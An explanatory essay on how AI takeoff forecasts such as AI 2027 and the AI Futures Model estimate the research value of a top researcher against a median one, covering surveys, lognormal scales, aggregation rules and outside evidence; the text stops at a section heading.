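# How AI takeoff forecasts value a top researcher against a median one

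## Why forecasts of automated AI research need a value for researcher quality

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period between AI that automates much of AI research and AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. Its length depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which produces better AI. Forecasters who model this loop have to estimate how much researcher quality affects progress, and some base their estimate on human researchers. They estimate how many times more research progress the best human researchers produce than median ones, then use this top-to-median ratio to estimate how much progress AI would add by becoming a better researcher.

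Two linked forecasts depend on the ratio most directly. The first, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research during 2027. In December 2025, they and two colleagues published a successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, which gives researcher quality a larger role. Other forecasters convert quality into extra labour or leave it out.

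### The research loop

AI research runs in a cycle. A researcher chooses a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it on the company's chips, studies the result and decides what to try next. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers for the institute Epoch AI, and their accounts fitted this pattern. Coding and debugging took a great deal of time, even for the senior researchers, while forming hypotheses and planning seemed to take little.

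The cycle uses coding, research taste and experiment compute. Coding covers writing the experiment, debugging it and keeping it running. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Experiment compute is the computing power a company uses for research experiments, and it limits how many can run at once and how large they can be. In the typical month Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, most of the company's compute goes into one big training run. Teams share the rest, and each completes about one small training run a week, with tiny warm-up runs in between to catch bugs. Faster coding shortens the gaps between runs but does much less to shorten the runs themselves.

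The line between coding and taste is blurry. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It makes finer divisions where a task seems to need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about those tasks in particular.

So far, AI has taken over coding faster than other parts of AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated how much this speeds up research. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding was half of a researcher's job and AI gave no help with the other half, a standard economic production function puts each researcher's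 output at 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its old level. Experiments also need compute, so research as a whole speeds up less, by about 1.8 times under one estimate of how much labour drives progress. Both figures would fall if AI writes wordier or less useful code than people do, and some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree with the analysis. Still, it is hard to dispute that an eightfold rise in one input produces a far smaller rise in progress when the other inputs stay fixed.

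### More workers, faster workers, better workers

AI can add to research by supplying more workers, faster workers or better ones. The first two are easy to measure, because a company can count its AI copies and time them, but the gains from both are limited by the compute available for experiments. Researchers who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own working time. Drawing on informal polls of researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that such a cut would leave each worker at 22% of full pace, so a 30-fold gain in speed would yield about 7 times the progress. They guessed that having 30 times as many workers would only triple progress again, with the extra workers doing things like watching experiments and stopping the unpromising ones early. On these guesses, 900 times the labour produces about 21 times the progress.

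Other estimates for the same 900-fold increase are mostly lower, and their ranges are wide. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) gives a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up in software progress, with a median of 8. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that abundant AI labour might make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. They expected waiting for experiments to remain a constraint, and saw better experimental design and better research directions as ways to get more out of the same compute.

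Forecasts need to treat better researchers separately from more or faster ones because a researcher with good taste learns more from each experiment, and so needs less of the experiment compute that extra copies and extra speed use up. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures experimental taste by how much compute a researcher needs to match an expert's score, so one who needs half as much as the expert has twice the taste. The best AI system tested, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the expert baseline. However, the benchmark supplies the research problem and covers only the design and interpretation of experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) set a more open task, which was to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently found. The best AI attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

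A common objection to fast takeoff starts from Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot shorten it, AI can at most double the pace of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer with an imaginary AI that is poor at implementing experiments but extremely good at choosing them. Each experiment takes as long to implement as before, but the experiments are so much more valuable that the pace of progress more than doubles. The reply is logically sound, but its force depends on how much better the best available experiments are than the ones people already pick. On that question, Kokotajlo and Lifland offer only their judgement that experiment selection alone could eventually improve at least a thousandfold beyond the best humans.

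To model any of this, a forecaster has to define "better" and estimate its value. Copies of an AI can be counted, but research quality has no natural unit. Human researchers are the obvious source of one, since they differ in skill and colleagues can at least try to judge how those differences affect results. Forecasters use the gap between the median and the best researcher to value an AI's improvement from ordinary to excellent, then extrapolate beyond it to value AI that is better than any human researcher.

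A forecast can leave out a value for researcher quality, but this limits what it can predict. Kwa's model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* treats early research taste as part of the planning that coding involves and leaves out later, superhuman taste. The speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of tasks that AI automates, so automating half the tasks doubles the pace of labour. Kwa therefore offers the model as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, and warns that takeoff afterwards could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development far more efficient.

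### How forecasters measure progress

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. If one week of work with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more training compute. AI Futures Project now calls this "uplift".

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company that doubles its training compute and triples its software efficiency has six times as much effective compute as before. Forecasters use effective compute as a general gauge of how capable an AI system is.

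Research also gets harder as people find the easy improvements, and forecasters summarise these diminishing returns in a number called *r*. It is the number of times research productivity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* = 2, increasing cumulative effort from 10 researcher-years to 20 doubles productivity twice, to four times its old level.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At *r* = 2, each doubling of productivity requires about 1.41 times as much effort as the one before. The AI workforce is by then twice as productive, so the doubling takes only 0.71 times as long. At *r* = 0.5, each doubling requires four times as much effort as the one before, so it takes twice as long even though the workforce is twice as productive. Forethought's range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, which includes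 values on both sides of 1.

### The milestones

Forecasters use five milestones to track progress from coding to superintelligence. An Automated Coder (AC) can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. Under AI Futures Project's working definition, a present-day company with no human coders that ran ACs on 5% of its compute would progress as fast as one with human coders and no AI. AI 2027 used a stronger milestone, the superhuman coder (SC). A company with an SC could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder.

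The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher at an AI company, including in taste. AI 2027 also required it to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous, but the AI Futures Model drops that requirement. The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has a similar lead over the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task.

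An AC or SC can be tested against a coding staff. The SIAR can't be tested this way, because it is defined by a multiple of the gap between the median researcher and the best. A forecaster who believes this gap is large is therefore also setting a more distant and more powerful SIAR.

### A scale on which each step multiplies

Adding the same distance repeatedly requires a scale with equal steps. AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model both use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. Distance along that curve is measured in standard deviations (SDs). Each SD multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, rather than adding a fixed amount as it would if the quantity itself followed a bell curve.

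Suppose that each standard deviation (SD) of research skill multiplies the value of a researcher's work by 1.5, and that the median researcher's work has a value of 1. The work of a researcher one SD above the median, at about the 84th percentile, then has a value of 1.5, and two SDs above the median the value is 2.25. The 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 SDs above the median, so the value there is 1.5^3.1, or about 3.5. If a researcher at that level counts as the best, an SIAR is another 6.2 SDs higher, and its work is worth about 12 times the best researcher's and 43 times the median researcher's.

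The same scale connects human skill to *r*. If each SD of skill multiplies research productivity by 1.5, one doubling of productivity corresponds to about 1.7 SDs. A forecaster can therefore use *r* to convert research effort into doublings, then convert those doublings into SDs of human skill.

The lognormal shape is an assumption, and it is weakest at the ends. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI companies hire above a cutoff, and that salaries suggest a much smaller gap between the worst researcher and the median than between the median and the best. They left this asymmetry out for lack of time. At the top end there are no real researchers to measure, because a bell curve puts only about one person in 10^20 as far up as the SIAR in this example. AI Futures Project defines such distances by imagining researchers drawn from parallel Earths, so nobody can check whether the ninth SD would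 be worth as much as the first.

### Which models include researcher quality

Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* and Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) both split research into many tasks and forecast how many of them AI can do. According to AI Futures Project, both determine research input from the share of automated tasks, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI workers, with no separate term for how good the researchers are. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 paper does adjust for AI becoming smarter, by converting the gain into an equivalent number of extra workers. In August 2026, AI Futures Project updated its AI Futures Model to include the time needed to train a new model before software improvements take effect, and kept the term for research taste.

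| Model | Term for researcher quality? | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast (April 2025) | Yes | Multiple of a company's research speed |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Yes | Value of research taste per SD |
| Davidson (2023) | No separate term | None |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Yes, as an adjustment to *r* | Equivalent number of parallel workers |
| Epoch AI's GATE (2025) | No separate term | None |
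| METR's simpler model (February 2026) | No | None |

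## What the ratio compares

AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model both use a top-to-median ratio, but they compare different things. AI 2027 compares two imaginary companies, one in which every employee is as good as the company's best and one in which every employee is as good as its median. The AI Futures Model compares two people, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the quantity as the ratio of top to median researchers' value per selected experiment. A ratio also depends on which skills it covers, what unit it uses, and whether the best and the median come from one company or a whole field. These choices can change the number tenfold even when the forecaster's view of researchers stays the same.

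### One gap, several numbers

AI 2027's figure for research taste is 3.25. It comes from a small survey in which Kokotajlo and Lifland asked people who had worked at leading AI companies how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as the best rather than the median. The figure for all skills together, including coding and engineering, was 6.25. If the effects of the skills multiply, the skills other than taste account for a factor of 6.25/3.25, or about 1.9. The taste figure is the relevant one for an AI that already codes better than any person, because it no longer has to catch up in coding.

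Both figures measure research progress with the company's compute held fixed. A forecaster could instead measure the value of labour by asking how many median researchers it would take to replace the better staff, and that number is much larger. If Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that 30 times the workers would triple progress holds at every scale, progress grows as the number of workers to the power 0.323 (ln 3/ln 30). Matching a 3.25-fold gain in progress would then take about 38 times as many median workers (3.25^(1/0.323)).

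Kokotajlo and Lifland define the SIAR by the value of its labour, leaving out compute bottlenecks, but their survey asked about research speed, which reflects those bottlenecks. They expected either unit to give roughly the same picture. The arithmetic supports this as long as a forecast keeps to one unit. Doubling the gap on a logarithmic scale squares both numbers, so if 38 workers produce 3.25 times the progress, 38² workers produce 3.25² times the progress. The danger is using a ratio measured in workers as a multiplier on progress. AI Futures Project prefers to measure taste directly and considers parallel workers a much less natural unit.

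The ratio also depends on which population the median researcher is drawn from. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median researcher at a leading AI company probably has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. The company's best researchers have roughly 10 to 33 times the taste of that worldwide median researcher. AI Futures Project met a similar problem when it defined ASI by the gap between the best and the median professional, since that gap depends on how large and how selective a profession is. It solved this by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the job, and using the median of that group.

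| Comparison | Number |
|---|---|
| All-best company against all-median company, taste only | 3.25 |
| The same two companies, all skills | 6.25 |
| The taste gap as a multiple of median workers | About 38 |
| A leading company's best against the worldwide median, taste only | About 10 to 33 |

The ratio between the best researcher and the median one also depends on how many researchers there are. In the AI Futures Model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best of 1,000, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.53. On the same curve, the best of 100 researchers has about 2.7 times the median's taste, and the best of 10,000 has about 4.8 times.

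### From individual researchers to a company

To estimate what AI as good as the best researcher would add to an AI company, a forecaster has to compare it with the company's real staff, which already includes some of the best people, rather than with an all-median staff. This requires a rule for combining individual researchers' contributions into the company's overall output.

Kokotajlo and Lifland judged that going from the real staff to an all-best staff would capture half of the speed-up from all-median to all-best. They halved the full 6.25-fold speed-up on a logarithmic scale, which means taking its square root, 2.5. By this estimate, an all-best company is 2.5 times as fast as the real one, which is 2.5 times as fast as an all-median one. Their 90% interval for the gain from real to all-best staff is 1.25 to 5.

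The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model takes the mean of the staff's taste. In a lognormal company with a ratio of 3.7, the natural logarithm of taste has an SD of (ln 3.7)/3.09, or 0.42. The mean exceeds the median by a factor of exp(0.42²/2), or about 1.09, so the real company is only 9% better than an all-median one. An all-best company therefore gains a factor of 3.7/1.09, or about 3.4, over the real one. Under the halfway rule, the gain would be √3.7, or about 1.9. With AI 2027's ratio of 6.25, the gain is 5.2 under the mean rule and 2.5 under the halfway rule.

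It is hard to make the rules agree by changing the ratio. If taste is lognormally distributed within a company, they agree only when the best researcher has about 14,000 times the median's taste (e^(3.09²)). The halfway rule makes more sense if the best researchers influence much more of the work than their own share. For example, if researchers with 3.7 times the median's taste chose 34% of a company's experiments and median researchers chose the rest, average taste would be 0.34 × 3.7 + 0.66, or about 1.9.

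Kwa objected to the mean rule in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, arguing that the top 0.3% of researchers probably add more than 0.3% × 3.7 to a company's taste because they can set research directions for others. Suppose one of them picks the experiments for a team of 100 people who would otherwise choose with median taste. The team's output rises from 100 to 370, a gain of 270, whereas that person's gain under the mean rule would be 2.7.

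Lifland largely agreed. The team had planned to replace the mean with another rule but did not get to it in time. Lifland thought a faithful version would be complicated because every human and every AI would need its own budget of experiment compute. The model also leaves out any benefit from combining human taste with AI taste.

If Kwa's objection is right, the gain from AI that only matches the best researcher is smaller, because the company was already getting much of that researcher's benefit. The gain from weaker AI is smaller too. In the AI Futures Model, AIs replace the researchers they are better than. Under the mean rule, an AI with exactly median taste would bring the bottom half of the staff up to the median, raising the company's average taste from 1.09 to 1.23, or by 12%. If the bottom half never chose the important experiments, replacing them would add almost nothing. Once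 AI makes all the choices, the company's taste is the AI's taste, and the rules differ only in the value they give for the original human company's taste.

### Taste as a choice among experiments

A simulation that Lifland wrote in early 2024 gives one concrete account of what the better researcher does differently, which a ratio of 3.7 doesn't show. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment has a value, meaning how much it is expected to improve the company's algorithms, and a set of times for designing, coding, running and analysing it. Ten research teams represent the whole company, and each can have up to three experiments in progress at once. A team with taste *T* draws *T* experiments at random and runs the one with the most value for the working time it needs, so a team with a taste of 14 chooses from 14 experiments and a team with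 a taste of 1 has to run the only one it draws.

We can estimate the value of *T* by ignoring differences in working time and assuming that the experiments' values follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones. The best of *T* draws is then worth, on average, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*T* times as much as an average experiment. For 14 draws the sum is 3.25, which happens to match AI 2027's taste ratio. A researcher who always picks the best of 14 ideas therefore gets, on average, 3.25 times as much from each experiment as one who picks at random.

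Real median researchers do better than picking at random, which makes a ratio of 3.25 much harder to reach. Suppose the median researcher runs the best of five ideas, worth 2.28 average experiments. Someone with 3.25 times that taste has to find experiments worth 7.4 average ones, which takes more than 900 draws. Finding experiments worth ten average ones takes over 12,000 draws, more than the entire pool. If the values of experiments were exponentially distributed, it would be hard to explain a large gap between good researchers and the best by the number of ideas they consider.

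Lifland's simulation used lognormal distributions, which can have much longer upper tails. The best of 14 draws typically lies about 1.66 SDs above the median experiment. If each SD doubles an experiment's value, the best draw is worth about 3 times the median experiment. If each SD multiplies the value by ten, the best draw is worth about 46 times the median. The researcher is equally selective in both cases, but selectivity matters far more when experiments differ widely in value. The top-to-median ratio therefore depends partly on the available experiments, and it could rise or fall as AI research moves on to new problems, even if the researchers stay the same.

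The simulation also simplifies taste by making it the same for every team. Letting it vary was still on Lifland's to-do list. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on research and experimentation, divides taste into coming up with promising proposals, telling better ones from worse ones, and refining them. In Lifland's simulation, a higher *T* gives a team more proposed experiments to choose from, but every team ranks them without error and none can refine them. Real researchers have to guess which idea is best, and one who thinks of 14 ideas but can't tell which is best does no better than one who thinks of a single idea.

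### Companies with weaker researchers

Another way to judge the ratio is to imagine a company losing its good researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) compares three imaginary companies that use the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 researchers and engineers working for a year. SlowCorp has 800 people of median quality working for a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 world-class researchers and engineers working for 50 years. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's entire output. By analogy, AutomatedCorp should outpace NormalCorp by at least a similar factor, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20.

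The comparison varies speed and headcount as well as staff quality, so the tenfold difference can't be attributed to quality alone. Changing only quality would still help test the halfway and mean rules, because they predict very different effects. If the ratio is 3.7, replacing a company's whole staff with median researchers would slow it by about 9% under the mean rule and 48% under the halfway rule. Anyone who expects that replacement to slow a leading AI company severely has a reason to doubt the mean rule.

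Greenblatt points out that the changes in quality are asymmetric. SlowCorp loses its best researchers while its median stays the same, and AutomatedCorp raises its median while its best stay about the same. A company may benefit greatly from having a few excellent researchers but gain much less from having thousands more. In a more symmetric version, everyone at SlowCorp gets worse by the same proportion, so its best researcher is as good as a leading company's median employee.

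This version divides everyone's taste by 3.7, so the company's taste falls by the same factor under both rules. Survey respondents could estimate how much slower such a company would be, and their answer would give the ratio without any assumption about how individual researchers' taste combines. The company is also fairly easy to picture. If the median researcher at a leading AI company has 3 to 10 times the taste of the worldwide median, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, then SlowCorp's median employee would be close to an ordinary AI researcher. Respondents would be estimating roughly how fast a leading company would progress if it kept its chips but had to hire from the middle of the field.

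Greenblatt and Lifland use the weaker company to argue that researchers better than today's would greatly speed up progress. They imagine aliens who have a similar amount of compute but think 50 times more slowly than humans, and whose researchers are all only as good as the human median. If human companies would far outpace the aliens, then faster and better researchers would help the aliens a great deal. Humans are in much the same position with respect to AI, so they should expect a similar gain unless they have a specific reason to think that the gains stop just above the human level.

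One possible reason is that companies have already balanced their spending between staff and compute. Losing staff could then hurt more than gaining staff would help, just as losing most of its water hurts a farm more than a large surplus helps it. Greenblatt doubts that this makes a large difference. The compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, so researchers have already worked with very different mixtures of labour and compute. Companies also can't just pay for much better employees, so they haven't carefully optimized the present quality of their staff.

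A stronger reason for doubt is that there may be a limit to how good the best available experiments are. If the values of experiments are exponentially distributed, going from one draw to 14 multiplies the value of the chosen experiment by 3.25, while going from 14 to 196, another 14-fold increase, multiplies it by only 1.8. Greenblatt accepts that researchers could in principle reach a point where they already choose the best experiments, but sees no particular reason to think they are close to it. The alien argument is therefore evidence against human researchers happening to be near the limit, but it doesn't establish how far above them the limit lies. Greenblatt suggests that a company could get better evidence by running real experiments in which it varies its labour and measures the result.

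### Whether one number can describe taste

All of these comparisons assume that researchers can be ranked on a single scale. If they can, good researchers should tend to agree about which experiments are worth running. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (2026), tested this by having ten AI safety researchers score AI-written research proposals. At first, the researchers agreed with one another on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among judgements held with strong confidence, they now agreed with researchers outside their pair 68% of the time, although this figure rests on only 65 comparisons.

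Low agreement does not rule out a single scale, because the researchers may have been measuring the same thing badly. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, then 53% agreement means that each picks the better proposal about 62% of the time, and 68% agreement means that each does so 80% of the time. The researchers may instead have wanted different things from a proposal. The study can't distinguish these explanations, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded.

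Researchers agreed with a confident colleague's ranking of two proposals more often, about 80% of the time, when the colleague had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This suggests that researchers share a rough sense of what separates a strong proposal from a weak one. It is weaker evidence about the difference between a good researcher and the best, which may depend on choices between proposals that all look reasonable. The participants had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, so the study provides little direct evidence about top researchers at AI companies.

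Even where researchers agree on quality, they may be good at different things. AI 2027's definition of an SAR reflects this by requiring the AI to match one outstanding researcher and have enough range to match other top researchers with complementary skills. Taste also varies with the size of the decision. *TastyBench*, a project to measure the research taste of language models, treats tactical taste as a separate kind and compares it to choosing how to climb a mountain. A researcher could have excellent tactical taste and still be poor at judging which problems are worth working on.

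A single number can still be a reasonable summary of human researchers if those who are good at one part of the job are mostly good at the others, or if a company's best people cover for one another's weaknesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland knowingly make a similar simplification when they define the progress multiplier, reducing differences between research agendas to one dimension. A single number is riskier for AI, which may combine abilities in ways that are rare among people. An AI might propose many more experiments than even the best human researcher but be no better than the median researcher at choosing between them. Its effect on progress would then depend on which of these two parts of taste was limiting research.

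## The evidence the forecasts cite

The ratios in AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model come mostly from the opinions of AI researchers. Lifland explained why in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk. A takeoff model has to estimate how much AI's research taste improves as its software improves, and nobody has measured this well. AI Futures Project therefore separately estimates how much taste varies among people and how fast AI moves through the human range. Lifland thinks staff at AI companies have at least some intuition about how much taste varies, so the forecasters asked people.

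For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland got a number only from the survey, but they also relied on their own observations of researchers, conversations with them, and salary differences.

### The AI 2027 survey

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight of their friends, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI 2027's two ratios between an all-best and an all-median company, 6.25 for all skills and 3.25 for taste, are the median answers from this survey. Before seeing the answers, they had guessed 4 for the all-skills ratio, so the survey raised their estimate.

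The overall figure is 6.25 in the description of the survey, about 6.5 in the estimate of a superintelligent AI researcher's effect, and about 6 in the response to objections. These differences are too small to matter much, but the response to objections also describes a different comparison, between a company made up of copies of its best researcher and one made up of copies of its median researcher. In the survey question, the staff are equally good but still different people.

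Copies of one researcher share the same blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this might matter a lot, and they guess that losing the diversity of a human staff would multiply research speed by between 0.25 and 0.95. A company of median copies would have the same problem, so the ratio between the two companies might not change much. But a person's answer could reasonably depend on whether they imagine a thousand copies of one top researcher or a thousand different top researchers.

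Kokotajlo and Lifland report the medians without the individual answers. With eight answers, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth, so 6.25 could come from middle answers of 5 and 7.5, or from 2.5 and 10. Even if the eight had been a random sample of staff at these companies, the true median would have only a 93% chance of lying between the second-lowest and second-highest answers.

The sample was also not random. Friends of two forecasters of fast takeoff may be more likely than their colleagues to think that better researchers would greatly speed up progress.

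Kokotajlo and Lifland also use separate interviews from March 2024, in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much AI progress would speed up if their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 20. If answers about better researchers vary as much, eight people are far too few to distinguish a ratio of 4 from one of 6.

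### The survey behind the AI Futures Model

The ratio in the AI Futures Model is 3.7. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that the model's range of human taste came mostly from surveying other people, and that a lot of uncertainty remained. One of these surveys had 12 respondents, and Lifland has advised taking its results with "a huge grain of salt". It covered researchers at the 90th percentile as well as the median and the top, so it also provides a little evidence on whether each standard deviation is worth about the same.

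When AI Futures Project announced the model, it listed the ratio as an input but did not derive the value of 3.7. The announcement doesn't include the survey's questions, a description of the respondents or the spread of their answers. It warns that only some of the model's values are based on empirical data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Without the derivation, it is safest to treat 3.7 as the forecasters' judgement, informed by a survey.

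We can still compare 3.7 with the earlier survey. In the AI Futures Model, research progress is proportional to taste if the number of experiments stays the same, so the ratio of two people's taste is also the ratio of progress between a company staffed entirely by one and a company staffed entirely by the other. On the model's curve, someone with 3.25 times the median's taste is about 2.8 SDs above the median, or roughly the best of 370 researchers. The two numbers therefore agree if respondents to the earlier survey were thinking of the best among a few hundred colleagues.

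This agreement adds only a little support, because the same forecasters gathered both sets of opinions and the later respondents may already have seen the figure in AI 2027.

### What the respondents were judging

The first survey's question about "the best" didn't specify the size of the group. Suppose a respondent knows the work of 30 colleagues well and thinks the best of them has 3.25 times the median's taste. The best of 30 is only about 1.8 SDs above the median, so each SD multiplies taste by 1.9, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 7.3 times the median's taste. If the respondent was instead thinking of the best of 1,000, the same answer implies a ratio of just 3.25 at that percentile, less than half as large.

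Researchers also identify their best colleagues partly by results, which depend on luck. Suppose a researcher's record is skill multiplied by luck, and the two vary equally on a logarithmic scale. A researcher whose record is ten times as good as the median would then typically have only about 3.2 times (√10) the median researcher's skill, and the rest of the difference would be due to luck. Someone who judges the best researchers by their famous successes, without allowing for luck, will overestimate how much better they would be than the median researcher at choosing the next experiment.

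No company has ever had a staff made up entirely of its best researchers, so respondents have to extrapolate from the few such people they know. One model suggests that this could make their estimates too high. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes an "apple-picking" model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which researchers search for ideas independently and ideas get harder to find as fewer remain. If each top researcher finds a tenth of the remaining ideas, the first finds 10% of the original stock and the tenth finds less than 4%, so the first is much more valuable to a company than the tenth. Real researchers can divide up the work and think differently from one another, which would weaken this effect.

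People's answers can also depend heavily on whether a question asks about the whole of a subject or its parts. The five employees interviewed in March 2024 estimated both the overall speed-up and the gains from particular improvements, such as catching bugs before running an experiment. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the overall estimates had a geometric mean of about 5, while multiplying together each person's separate estimates gave an average of 14. In a survey about researcher quality, asking separately about choosing directions, designing experiments and interpreting results might likewise give a much larger taste ratio than asking about taste as a whole.

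AI Futures Project points to a similar problem in a 2023 survey of AI academics. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The difference between these milestones doesn't seem large enough to explain a gap of almost 70 years.

Speed and value are also easy to confuse. In a survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR thinks respondents often answer such questions by considering speed instead, which would usually overstate the gain. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster, even though the project hardly needs one.

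With human researchers, the error could go the other way. The best researcher may spend as long on each experiment as anyone else but choose far better experiments, so a respondent who thinks about how quickly colleagues work could underestimate the value of that researcher's taste. The AI 2027 question is about how much *faster* research would go, which could encourage this mistake, although it covers the whole company rather than one person's working speed.

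These problems don't all bias the ratio in the same direction, so a forecaster can't correct for them just by raising or lowering it. The surveys show that some people with direct experience of leading AI companies think the best researchers are several times as good as the median. They provide much weaker evidence about whether the ratio is 2, 4 or 8.

### Pay

AI companies pay their best researchers far more than the rest, and Kokotajlo and Lifland treat this as evidence of a large gap in ability. Epoch AI estimates that the top researchers at leading companies earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and possibly over a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher. But small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several weaker workers can't replace it. Suppose a company can run ten large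 experiments, and a top researcher would learn something important from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all get the same two insights. The top researcher is only 1.5 times as good, but the extra insight may improve a product with almost a billion users. Top researchers may also earn more because they manage teams or know a competitor's secrets.

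A 100-fold pay gap therefore need not mean a 100-fold gap in research quality, which is a good reason not to calculate the ratio from salaries. It is a weaker objection to the ratios the forecasters use, which are already far smaller than the pay gaps. Epoch AI's explanation also supports part of the case for modelling taste separately, since it assumes that a company short of compute can't make up for poor judgement by hiring more people. But the pay gaps are as consistent with a ratio of 1.5 as with 3.7 or 6.25.

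### An outside check from other complex jobs

Research on other occupations provides a check independent of AI researchers' opinions of one another. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) compared how much workers' output varied in different kinds of jobs. In non-sales jobs, the standard deviation of output was about 19% of the mean in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. Output varied considerably more in sales jobs.

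To turn these figures into a ratio, we have to assume a distribution. If output is lognormal with an SD equal to 48% of the mean, the SD of its natural logarithm is √ln(1 + 0.48²), or about 0.455. The 99.9th percentile is 3.09 of these SDs above the median, which makes output there e^(0.455 × 3.09), or about 4.1, times the median. If output were normally distributed instead, the same spread would put the 99.9th percentile at 1 + 3.09 × 0.48, or about 2.5, times the median.

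| Job complexity, excluding sales | SD as a share of mean output | 99.9th percentile over median, lognormal | 99.9th percentile over median, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 32% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| High | 48% | 4.1 | 2.5 |

The lognormal result for complex jobs is close to the AI Futures Model's 3.7, which corresponds to an SD of about 44% of the mean. This similarity doesn't confirm the 3.7, because that figure covers only taste, whereas Hunter and colleagues studied output from the whole job. AI 2027's figure of 6.25 is more comparable because it covers all skills. If the best researcher in that survey was at the 99.9th percentile, 6.25 corresponds to an SD of about 65% of the mean, well above the 48% for complex jobs.

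The distribution for complex jobs may also not be lognormal. The blog post *How good are the best?*, quoting a summary of the same research, says the top 10% of workers in complex jobs produce 80% more than average. A bell curve with an SD of 48% would put them 84% above average, and the lognormal curve would put them 104% above. The 80% figure is closer to the bell curve's, which suggests a ratio nearer 2.5, unless whoever calculated it had assumed a bell curve.

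These jobs also may not resemble AI research. The summary quoted in the blog post lists measures such as the value of a salesperson's sales, the number of patients a doctor treats, standardised tests and supervisors' ratings, and says they may not track the real value of the work. A count of patients treated doesn't show whether the doctor made the right diagnosis, and a count of experiments would miss most of what forecasters mean by taste. Supervisors' ratings can also hide large differences at the top, because on a scale from 1 to 10, someone five times as good as a worker rated 8 can score no higher than 10.

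Output also adds up differently in research. A doctor who treats four times as many patients does the work of four ordinary doctors. But on Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about the value of extra workers, 4.1 times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips would make only about 1.6 times as much progress. The result from complex jobs could therefore support a ratio of about 4 if the best researcher gets more from each experiment, or about 1.6 if the best researcher just does more ordinary work.

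Leading AI companies are very selective, and performance varies less among the people an employer hires than it would if the employer hired every applicant. This could make the gap between a top researcher and a median one smaller within a company than in an ordinary profession. But a small improvement in judgement could have a large effect if it changes how a company uses a great deal of compute.

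### Evidence from science

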